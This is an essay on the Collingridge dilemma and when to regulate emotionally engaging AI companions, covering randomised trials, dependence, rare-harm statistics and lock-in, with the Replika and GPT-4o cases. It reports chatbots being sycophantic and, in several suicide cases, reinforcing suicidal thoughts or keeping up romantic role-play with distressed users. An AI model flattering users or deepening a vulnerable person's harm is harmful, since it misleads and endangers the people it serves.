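# When to regulate emotionally engaging AI: the Collingridge dilemma, lock-in and reversible release

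## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and why does emotionally engaging AI raise it?

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem of timing in the control of technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms, users and governments have arranged so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a researcher at the University of Aston in England, called this the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It has been a standard reference since then for people who study how societies should handle new inventions.

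The Collingridge dilemma now arises with chatbots that people confide in, befriend or love. If a government restricts them now, it acts on a few years of evidence, but if it waits, it may have to take away something that much of its population has come to rely on. How well the dilemma fits these chatbots depends on what Collingridge meant by it, which was much more than the one sentence most writers quote.

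### Missing knowledge and missing power

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out Collingridge's two starting conditions for avoiding a technology's bad effects. Somebody must know that the technology has or will have these effects, and somebody must be able to change it to prevent them. The two conditions seldom hold at once. Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could have changed its design or use fairly easily, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the drain on oil supplies. By the time Collingridge wrote, those effects were obvious, but the car was extremely hard to change.

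Collingridge held that people may suspect harm early on, but nobody can identify it with "sufficient confidence to justify the imposition of disruptive controls" (quoted from his book in Liebert and Schmidt's 2010 paper, *Towards a prospective technology assessment*). A government may therefore have warnings but lack evidence strong enough to overrule investors and customers.

Societies lose the power to change a technology through what Collingridge called entrenchment. Economists, after Brian Arthur's work on increasing returns to adoption, call much the same thing lock-in. People, firms and institutions have adapted to the technology so far that changing it is slow and costly. This happens partly because technologies come to depend on one another, as cars do with roads, filling stations and suburbs, so that redesigning one affects the others. The preface to the 1980 book, which *Speculating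 About Robot Moral Standing* quotes, describes a technology at this stage as "part of the whole economic and social fabric". The law professor Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, puts more weight on political resistance from groups that gather around a technology and have an interest in its survival.

### Deciding under ignorance

Collingridge thought that most attempts to escape the dilemma relied on better forecasting, and that they would fail. This is the part of his argument that others have taken up least. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) reviewed how his work is used by researchers on responsible innovation, the study of how to steer research towards social ends. They found that these researchers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the ideas he developed from it.

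Collingridge was arguing against Bayesian decision theory, in which a chooser lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products and takes the option with the highest total. He argued that early in a technology's life the chooser cannot complete the list, let alone supply the probabilities, so the choice is made under ignorance rather than risk. He drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute a theory but never prove it. Collingridge argued that, similarly, nobody can show in advance that a decision is right, though people can discover afterwards that it was wrong. So decision makers should spend less effort on being right the first time and more on making sure that errors come to light early and do little damage.

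Collingridge turned this into several criteria, of which corrigibility is the central one. A decision is corrigible when people can find a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only small damage that they can soon undo. This is unrelated to the AI-safety sense of the word, which describes an AI system that accepts correction from its operators. For example, a council that uses planters to close a shopping street to cars can reopen it the next morning, which it couldn't do if it had dug up the road and laid a stone plaza. The council must also count the shops' customers to learn whether it should reopen the street. Collingridge called this monitoring, which he defined as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error".

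Controllability, as Genus and Stirling read Collingridge, is broader than the ability to fix one error in a technology. It concerns how effectively, cheaply and promptly a society can redirect the technology's whole course. If a district empties, a bus company can redraw its route over a weekend, while a tram company has to lift the track and lay it elsewhere. The cost of moving the track is an example of what Collingridge called the control cost, the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. When this cost isn't known beforehand, as is often the case, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if the choice turns out badly.

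Flexibility means keeping options open. A country that draws its electricity from many small generators of several types can retire one type if it proves dangerous. A country with a few giant stations of a single design has to live with them or go dark. The first country gives up economies of scale in exchange. Collingridge regarded corrigibility, controllability and flexibility as three descriptions of the same skill, and he admitted that the skill is expensive. (His vocabulary wobbles at this point. In a passage that Croy quotes, "high control costs" are the price of having a controllable system, whereas by his own definition a controllable system is one with low control costs. The sense in the tram example is the useful one.)

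A technology is insensitive to error when people quickly find and fix a wrong choice, and when the choice would "make little difference to the final pay-off" anyway. For example, if a school picks the weaker of two spelling books for one term, the pupils learn a little less and the school then changes the book.

Collingridge used energy planning to illustrate the hedging circle, a trap that planners need to escape. Planners fear blackouts more than surplus, so they forecast high demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more. The planners see the growth they forecast and build again. Smaller stations or better insulation always look riskier, because the planners count only the error of supplying too little. The forecast seems to come true, partly because building the stations helped to create the demand.

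### Obstacles to correction

Collingridge saw competition, as well as entrenchment, as an obstacle to correcting a technology. Once rival firms or nations agree on what its future looks like, they race to perfect that version and stop looking at others.

Experts can be an obstacle too. Collingridge thought they were often too optimistic, too technical and too close to the large organisations that commission their work. Some sides in a dispute have more money for expertise than others, and official secrecy protects key facts from criticism. Sometimes one authority dominates a field, as Robert Kehoe did on the safety of lead in the 1930s. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with a scientist acting as an advocate, provided that others could challenge the claims.

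Scale was the obstacle Collingridge studied longest. His cases were high-rise blocks built from prefabricated parts, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in poor countries and the American space shuttle. All had long lead times, large units and high capital costs, and all needed specialised infrastructure. Such projects may be cheap to run once they work, but if building them was a mistake, it takes years to find out and a great deal of money to fix. Collingridge took from the political scientist Charles Lindblom a preference for small steps, with the people affected pushing back at each one, and concluded that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explains how to decide who counts as affected, and that a problem such as climate change may call for large steps soon.

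### Objections

Croy objects that Collingridge rejected prediction even though his own advice requires it. Corrigibility costs money, and how much a developer should spend on it depends on how bad and how frequent the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have priced a system to monitor it either. Collingridge's partial answer was that one can judge a system's flexibility by looking at the system alone, without knowing what it will meet in the world. Croy grants that a developer may be able to tell this way which of two systems is more flexible, but not whether the extra flexibility is worth its price. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, a less flexible approach may be the reasonable one.

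This seems right, but it weakens the theory more than its practical use, because total ignorance is rare. Croy's own example is the electric car, whose effects people in 1990 could forecast far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. He proposes only that some of the versions of a technology under development should always be easy to correct. Emotionally engaging chatbots are closer to the electric car. Even if psychologists knew nothing about chatbots before the first one went on sale, they knew a fair amount about loneliness, dependence and persuasion.

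Another criticism concerns how Collingridge framed the problem. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find three assumptions behind the dilemma. The first is that a technology moves in order from research to development to market, with an early phase and a late phase, though Collingridge is vague about where one ends and the other begins. The second is that knowing about a technology means predicting its factual consequences, so nothing counts as knowledge of it until its effects have appeared. The third is that control comes from outside, typically from politicians, rather than from the researchers and engineers who make the technology. Liebert and Schmidt compare this stance to that of an engineer who watches a machine from outside, predicts its motion and adjusts it.

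They reject all three. They argue that much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, so people can examine a project's purpose and potential long before anyone can observe its effects. In their companion paper, they go further and say that the dilemma arises only for someone who treats science and society as separate. They also worry that Collingridge's criteria, taken seriously, might stop new technologies altogether.

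The argument about purpose has some force for chatbots. A company that gives its product a name, a memory and an affectionate voice wants users to grow attached, and a regulator can see this from the design without waiting ten years for data. But the regulator can't tell from the design whether the attachment will hurt anyone.

Other critics had earlier made a similar charge, calling Collingridge's view "externalist" because it separated technology from society too sharply. He replied in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling find this reply a little defensive, but his case studies partly support it, since they trace inflexible technologies to closed dealings between policy makers and large firms. Separating technology from society can also do practical harm. According to *Moral dilemmas of animal production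 systems*, some experts have used a version of the dilemma to keep future users out of the design process, arguing that an early-stage product is too vague for users to picture in their lives. The paper's objection is that users and designers influence each other from the beginning.

The dilemma remains, but its severity depends on what people and institutions decide. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes this point about AI, and notes that Collingridge never called the problem insurmountable. Parson's review of four decades of environmental and safety regulation supports this view. He finds that rich democracies controlled many technological risks rather well, though usually late. They did best where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with exhaust fumes, or where operators could build caution into a small number of facilities,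 as in civil aviation. They did worse where the risk depended on how people changed their behaviour in response to the product, as with the effect of smartphones and social media on adolescents. Parson thinks the dilemma is strongest in cases of this type.

### Chatbots as friends

Emotionally engaging AI belongs to that harder group. The term covers any conversational AI that users relate to as a friend, confidant or partner, whether or not anyone sells it for that purpose. "AI companion" is a narrower term for a chatbot product with a lasting persona that its maker designs or markets for friendship, romance or emotional support. Researchers usually define companions by what they are built for. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), for instance, describes systems for sustained social and emotional interaction, rather than systems that only answer questions or help with separate tasks.

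The wider term is necessary because people turn to general language models as well as companion apps for support, company and even intimacy, as *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) notes. A survey in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A third of that group, or about 9% of all the adults surveyed, consider the bot a friend. A law limited to AI companions would leave out most of these people, but extending it to every chatbot would cover many products that nobody befriends. This is one example of the trouble with regulating artificial intelligence by name, which Parson lists among the technologies whose names are too loose for that purpose.

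Emotionally engaging AI has spread quickly. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, less than four years before the Elon survey appeared. A company can also add a warmer voice or a longer memory to an assistant that people already use, and the change reaches all of them within days, without the purchases and road building that cars required.

Knowledge about the effects comes more slowly. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether lonely people seek out the chatbots, whether the chatbots affect their social lives, or whether something else accounts for both. A longer study could help to separate these explanations,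 but it would take years. Someone who was 15 when Gallup surveyed them will be 25 in 2036, and only around then could a researcher see whether years of confiding in a chatbot had affected their adult friendships or relationships.

There are also early signs that emotionally engaging AI is becoming hard to control. *From Reliance to Overreliance* lists ways in which reliance can become excessive: users defer to the system on important judgments, put it ahead of the people they know, or find it hard to disengage. It also cites studies in which users were distressed when their access was disrupted. In Collingridge's terms, that distress is a difficulty of control, and an unusual one because it falls on the people the remedy should protect.

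A chatbot, however, is much easier to change than a nuclear power station, because a developer can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon. If these systems do become hard to change, the reasons will lie mostly with users, firms and institutions rather than the technology. Some suspected harms also appear quickly. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions reported cases of self-harm alongside emotional dependence. It calls the risks of companions "underexplored" and also notes possible benefits against loneliness and depression. A regulator can learn of a self-harm case within weeks and act on it. But for slow harms, such as a change in how teenagers learn to get along with other people, waiting for proof could mean waiting until the habit is established.

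## What do early studies of emotionally engaging AI show, and what can they not show?

Researchers can answer some questions about emotionally engaging AI within a month by randomly assigning adults to different chatbots, or to either a chatbot or another pastime, and comparing the groups at the end. Three teams published such trials in 2025. In the largest, people enjoyed a warm chatbot less as the weeks passed but became sadder to lose it. None of the teams showed that a few weeks of chatting made the average person better or worse off. Regulators can learn much less from these trials about teenagers, rare but severe harms, or changes that take years.

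### Setting the dose

The largest trial came from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people talk every weekday to a chatbot that behaves as if it wants a relationship. This behaviour included joking, displaying emotion, claiming lived experience, gradually confiding in the user and showing interest in them.

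Kirk and colleagues took their design from pharmacology, where researchers give different groups different doses of a drug. Their dose was the strength of a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which its layers revise one after another. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at a chosen layer to push the model's replies towards a trait. Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one businesslike, and adjusted the vector until adding it made the friendly reply more likely and subtracting it made the businesslike reply more likely. If h is the model's list of numbers at the chosen layer and v is the vector, the steered model continues from h + λv, where λ is the dose. At 0 the model behaves as usual. In the trials, +1 was the warmest setting and −1 the coldest.

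A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler than steering the model, but participants could have overridden it. When the researchers simulated users who demanded a change of manner, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. However, steering also made the warmer versions more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so some of the effects attributed to warmth in this trial may have come from the chatbot agreeing with users.

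Kirk and colleagues enrolled 2,028 British adults, matched to the census by age, gender and race, to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes each weekday for a month. They randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, with about 400 people per dose. They also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters, or debates about UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again a month later. The researchers did not randomise people between the two trials, so comparing one session with a month of sessions gives weaker evidence than comparing doses.

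### Liking it less and missing it more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured both. After the first conversation, participants rated the warm chatbots (those with λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because participants had tired of the warm chatbots and grown to like the cold ones at almost the same rate. They rated the two about equally helpful.

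Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers called separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm chatbots. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all the groups, and slightly faster with the warmer chatbots, even as people felt less and less understood. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so the weekly average overstates the evidence for a slowly growing dependence. The rise is better evidence of how people feel when somebody takes a chatbot away, which matters for any regulator who plans to act later.

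The researchers also looked for attachment in people's behaviour. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or stay, unpaid, to say goodbye. Of these participants, 44% stayed, and the odds of staying were twice as high as after a single session. The warm chatbots raised people's stated interest in seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points.

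For 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while wanting rose. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as an early signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person will show the pattern. If the warm chatbot is also used for emotional conversations and the cold one for political debate, the figure is one in 11. This is a loose test of dependency because it counts any fall in liking and rise in wanting, however slight, and few clinicians would base a diagnosis on it.

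Most effects peaked at a λ of 0.5, so more warmth did not always mean more attachment, and the most effusive version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28. If the trend has continued, developers have been moving towards the level at which people become most attached.

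This attachment brought no measurable benefit to health. Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing before and after the month. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make even a modest average effect of warmth over four weeks unlikely. People felt a little better straight after talking to a warm chatbot, but this improvement shrank over the month.

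People who discussed their feelings finished with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy. Compared with the single-session group, the people who debated policy had improved, while those who discussed their feelings had not changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed benefit more than direct harm, though they did not randomise the comparison with the single-session group.

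### Why first impressions mislead

Developers usually train their models on ratings that people give after a single conversation. If this trial had ended after one day, the warm version would have shown a large lead and no apparent drawback. In the single-session trial, the warm chatbots had no detectable effect a month later on people's interest in AI companionship or their belief that AI is conscious, whereas a month of repeated use affected both. A one-day test therefore overstates how much people will keep enjoying a warm chatbot and misses the attachment that builds up over time.

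The trial may have been too short to show the full size of the error. The lead was shrinking by about 0.36 points a session and, at that pace, would have disappeared after about eleven more weekdays, although such trends often level off.

The Collingridge dilemma is partly a lack of early knowledge, and for chatbots some of that knowledge is cheap to get. Kirk and colleagues needed four weeks and about 2,000 volunteers, whom they paid £12 an hour plus bonuses. A company that gives its assistant a warmer personality after a few days of user ratings has much less excuse for not knowing the effects than a carmaker had in 1908.

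### Text, voice and word games

Results for chatbot features other than warmth are harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

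Participants as a whole finished the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less. The trial cannot show that ChatGPT caused either change, because it had no group that went without a chatbot. The season or a holiday could have caused both.

The finding that matters most to critics of chatbots is that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But the participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. Someone going through a bad month, for example, might talk to a chatbot more and see friends less.

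Fang and colleagues did randomise the voices. Among people with the same daily use, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though the advantage faded with longer use. This comparison is also flawed, because the voices led people to talk for longer (about 6 minutes a day with the expressive voice, against 4 with text), and comparing people with equal use leaves out the part of the voices' effect that came from that extra time.

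The two trials also had different results for intimate conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics made people rely on the chatbot more than political ones did. Fang and colleagues found that people given personal topics were a little lonelier, but less dependent, than people who chose their own. The trials used different comparison groups and questionnaires, so both results may be right. Neither trial gives much support for a rule that simply bans expressive voices or personal topics.

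Neither team randomised people between a chatbot and no chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) came closest to this in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a popular AI companion, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The 155 who finished showed no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

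Replika was also easy to give up. Four weeks after the trial ended, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept chatting, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games. This counts against the view that companions are unusually addictive, at least for people paid to try one in a study. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly good ones. Guingrich and Graziano found no sign that lonelier or more troubled participants reported larger effects.

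Their null result is much less precise than that of Kirk and colleagues. With about 78 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, by a standard power calculation. It would probably have missed an effect half that size, though such an effect would matter a good deal across a whole population.

### People who already have an AI companion

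The trials recruited people who mostly had no attachment to a chatbot and had them use one for between about half an hour and just over an hour a week. Committed users spend far longer. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) surveyed 467 British and American adults who talked to AI for social purposes, and they averaged 5.5 hours a week. Three-quarters of them named a general assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion.

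Sahandi and Banks offer some of the better evidence of a benefit. They sorted these users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those with an intimate bond. Users with closer bonds felt more cared for and connected, but loneliness varied only weakly between the groups. They infer that AI may meet an immediate need for closeness without resolving a wider disconnection from people. The survey covered current users at a single point in time, so it leaves out anyone who tried a companion, disliked it and left. The link between bond and connection may also be partly circular, since a person who describes a close bond is likely to report feeling close.

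Users may transfer some of their attachment from one chatbot to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people with AI companions chat once a week with a plain research chatbot. Participants saw it quite differently from their own companions at first, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. If that holds more widely, a user who loses one companion may soon form a similar relationship with another product, and restricting a single app would achieve little.

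The Gallup survey of 15- to 22-year-olds, published in November 2026, covers the age group that the trials left out. Gallup ran it online with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. The link between AI friendship and loneliness could run in either direction, but about 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, according to Gault. Since 33% had used AI as a companion, at least three-quarters of those users must have had such a friendship too.

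Young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for company, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether this use added to human friendship or replaced it. Opinions of AI friends also varied widely by country. Among people who had one, almost half of Australians rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% of Poles, so results from British and American volunteers may not apply in other countries.

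### Harms that take longer than a trial

Trials lasting a few weeks can detect changes in mood, enjoyment and how much people miss a chatbot. A person in crisis can also come to serious harm in that time. Critics worry about three other harms that develop too slowly or too widely for such trials to detect.

Adolescent development is the clearest example of what these studies cannot show. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, as did Guingrich and Graziano, and the average age in Fang's trial was 40. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, warn that long exposure to artificial intimacy in youth may impair the ability to form relationships. A finding that adults were no lonelier after a month does not show that adolescents would avoid this harm.

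Displacement of relationships is also slow to appear, because friendships seldom lapse within four weeks. Even a longer trial wouldn't measure the effects on people outside it. If a man in the trial stops calling his brother because he confides in a chatbot instead, the brother may be the lonelier of the two.

Changes in norms may be even harder to study. If teenagers in general come to expect a friend to be always available and never annoyed, those who have never used a chatbot will encounter that expectation too, so there will be no unaffected control group. Kirk and colleagues found a hint of how such a change might begin. After a month, people with warm chatbots placed them 14 points further towards "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and were 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious. Whether those beliefs last is unknown.

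The products also change faster than researchers can study them. Kirk and colleagues ran their trials between April and June 2025 on Llama-3.1-70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones of the time. OpenAI has since removed GPT-4o, the model that Fang and colleagues tested, despite protests from its users. By the time a ten-year study begun today ended, nobody would be using the chatbots it had tested. Similar delays have prolonged the dispute over social media and teenagers' mental health.

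### The arithmetic of rare harms

Participants in the trials by Kirk and colleagues could press a "Report Harm" button during any conversation, and they pressed it only for technical faults. This shows that they reported no other problems through the button, but not that the chatbots were safe.

If a trial of 2,000 chatbot users finds no serious harm, it rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates of serious harm above about 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%. At any higher rate, the chance that all 2,000 users would escape harm is below 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because for a trial of n people the limit is about 3/n. Fraser and colleagues put ChatGPT's users at 800 million, and a rate of 3 in 2,000 among them would mean 1.2 million people seriously harmed.

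The 1.2 million figure is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. It applies only to people like the participants who use the product as they did, so it doesn't cover, for example, a lonely 15-year-old who talks to an AI companion for five hours a night.

Larger trials would only slowly lower the highest event rate that researchers can't rule out. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 participants without one event. A rate just under 1 in 100,000 would still mean almost 8,000 people among 800 million.

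Suicide is harder to study than this, because it also happens without chatbots, so researchers would have to detect an increase over the ordinary rate of roughly one death per 10,000 people a year worldwide. At that rate, they would expect 0.015 deaths in a four-week trial of 2,000 people. If chatbots doubled the risk, they would expect 0.03, a difference too small to detect. A trial would need about 250,000 people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve it. Evidence on such harms will have to come from companies' records, health statistics and individual cases.

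### The weight of a single death

Legislators acted because of individual cases. Fraser and colleagues list several, including three deaths. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide after a long romantic involvement with a chatbot on Character.AI, a companion platform. A Belgian father died after a chatbot on the app Chai reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Adam Raine died after talking at length to ChatGPT while in acute distress.

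Fraser and colleagues call these deaths "sentinel events", a hospital safety term for an incident serious enough that a single case warrants investigation. They accept that the deaths do not establish that chatbots cause suicide in general. But the cases do show plausible ways harm could happen. Similar features recur on different platforms: intense emotional exchanges, a chatbot that presents itself as humanlike, replies that reinforce a dangerous belief, and no interruption or referral to a person.

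Case reports cannot show how often chatbots contribute to suicide. Even if chatbots had no effect, about 80,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year at the ordinary rate, and many of them would leave chatbot conversations behind. Missing cases bias the evidence in both directions. Fraser and colleagues think that deaths involving chatbots are under-reported because coroners rarely record whether the person had been talking to one. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that chatbots may sometimes help prevent suicide, but prevented deaths do not appear in inquests or lawsuits.

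A lawsuit can reveal more than a news report because a court can compel a company to hand over transcripts and internal documents that researchers would not otherwise see. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and many cases settle before a judge or jury has tested them. Even a verdict only determines responsibility for one death under one country's law and does not measure the risk to other users.

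Transcripts are enough evidence for some decisions. If a chatbot kept up a romantic role while a child talked about dying, a regulator can see the fault in the transcript, whether or not it caused the child's death. The regulator can require the company to fix it without knowing how often it happens. But to decide whether companions should be available to teenagers at all, the regulator would need to know how many teenagers they harm and how many they help, which can't be learned from transcripts, however many are collected.

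## How does emotionally engaging AI become hard to change or withdraw?

While researchers gather evidence, people keep talking to their chatbots, and the chatbots become harder to change. Users grow attached and build up saved conversations, makers earn income from the chatbots, and copies of the models sit on private computers. In 2023 Luka, the maker of Replika, withdrew a version of its chatbot that many users loved, and OpenAI did the same in 2025. Within two months, each company had restored some of what it had removed. OpenAI removed its model from ChatGPT again in 2026 and did not reverse the decision.

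### Increasing returns

The standard economic account of lock-in comes from Brian Arthur's 1989 paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. A technology has increasing returns to adoption when each new user makes it more valuable to the next, for example because a larger user base pays for improvements. Arthur showed that small chance events can then decide which of two technologies dominates the market, and that the better one may lose.

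Suppose that two chatbots, Ash and Birch, compete for users who arrive one at a time. Half the users value Ash at 10 points and Birch at 8, and the other half value Birch at 10 and Ash at 8. Each existing user of a chatbot adds 0.1 points to its value for everybody. At first people follow their tastes, and the lead changes by chance. But once Ash is more than 20 users ahead, its lead is worth more than 2 points, so every later arrival chooses Ash, even those who prefer Birch. One of the two chatbots is certain to reach such a lead eventually, after about 440 arrivals on average.

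Suppose that Ash has 300 users and Birch has 100, and Birch's maker finds an improvement worth 5 points to everybody. All 400 people would be better off together on Birch than together on Ash. Those who prefer Ash would get 53 points instead of 50, and the others 55 instead of 48. But nobody moves, because a person who prefers Ash and switched alone would drop from 40 points to about 23.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in the 1990s that harmful lock-in of this kind is much rarer than the theory suggests, because if a move would benefit everyone, somebody can usually profit by organising it. In the example, Birch's maker could give the first people to switch about 17 points' worth of free service each and recover the money once the rest had followed. Liebowitz and Margolis also examined the standard historical example, the QWERTY keyboard. They found that the evidence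 for the rival Dvorak layout was poor and that August Dvorak had helped produce some of it.

Their argument works best for faults that buyers notice. If a chatbot harms users without their noticing, or harms someone else, such as a brother the user stops calling, no rival can make money by fixing the fault.

Arthur's model also fits AI companions less well than it fits social networks. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a companion works just as well if none of the user's friends use it. Other users still help a little, since their subscriptions pay for better models, but most of the increasing returns come from the user's own history with the product. If a user likes Ash and Birch equally at the start, and each conversation with Ash adds 0.1 points to its value for them, then after 200 conversations they will stay with Ash unless Birch becomes 20 points better.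 Economists call this 20-point gap a switching cost.

The loss a user feels on leaving an AI companion comes from their own attachment to it, so they can leave without persuading anyone else to leave too, and new users have no attachment to lose. A government could therefore restrict a companion for new users and exempt people already attached to it, although any harm to those people would continue.

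### Attachment and memory

A month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues showed that attachment forms within weeks. It is much stronger in committed users. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 101 Replika users, who on average felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, with only close family ranking higher. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn permanently losing various things. On a 100-point scale, they averaged 64 for their Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet.

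These people volunteered through Replika's online communities, so they were probably more devoted than most users. They were also predicting their grief, and people often overestimate how badly a loss will affect them.

Stored memories and personas make leaving harder. A companion's character depends on both saved text, such as instructions, memories and old chats, and the model that processes it. Users can move the text fairly easily. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* describes users teaching each other to carry their companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Anthropic's assistant. But they cannot take the model with them, because the company that owns it keeps it. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one ChatGPT user wrote, in a post that Lai (2026) quotes in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Lai calls this "platform-bound companionship", and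 argues that people who see their companion this way will protest when it changes, because leaving would not save the companion.

This obstacle grows with every conversation, so it is greatest for people who have used the service longest. A right to export their data would lower it, which would help users leave a bad provider but also help them evade a regulator by moving the same persona to a service outside the regulator's reach.

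### Replika in 2023

Replika offered subscribers erotic role-play. On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka, the app's developer, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. It gave Luka 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide, for adults as well as minors.

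Luka had not warned users. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues recount that users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last, and that many described a sudden rejection by a partner. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February go back to the old version.

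De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Positive and negative posts were about equally common before Replika removed the feature, but afterwards there were 141 negative posts a day and 60 positive ones. The removal almost certainly caused the rise, because negative posts did not become more common over the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update that did not affect relationships. The posts don't measure how many users were upset, since people who were content had less reason to write.

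Revenue probably mattered here as well as grief. Luka charged about $20 a month, or $300 for a lifetime subscription, and roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with it. A company that depends on subscriptions can't offend that many customers for long, and lifetime subscribers have some reason to feel cheated when the product changes. The industry's income could become a larger obstacle over time. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) cites a consultancy's forecast that the market for AI companions will reach $141 billion by 2030. Such forecasts are often too high, but companies that invest based on them will still resist restrictions.

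The Replika case gives mixed evidence on lock-in. One national regulator changed the product worldwide within days, so it was technically easy to change. The burden fell mostly on adults outside Italy, who were not the order's concern. Luka then reversed the change only for existing users, as one would expect if the difficulty of switching is personal to each user. Italy did not give way. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and Replika remains banned there, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

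### GPT-4o, from default to retirement

Replika's makers sold it as a companion. GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the default model in ChatGPT, and people used it for companionship as well as for tasks like spreadsheets and short stories. A government can hardly ban a product with so many uses, because too many people need it for something other than companionship. This obstacle forms very quickly, since people already use the assistant for other tasks before anyone befriends it. But the developer can still replace a particular model or manner of speaking, so the obstacle protects these much less than it protects the assistant itself.

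On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users at once. At the launch event it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, as Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than GPT-4o. OpenAI had already withdrawn one GPT-4o update in April for sycophancy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, some because they had lost a tool for their work and others because they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

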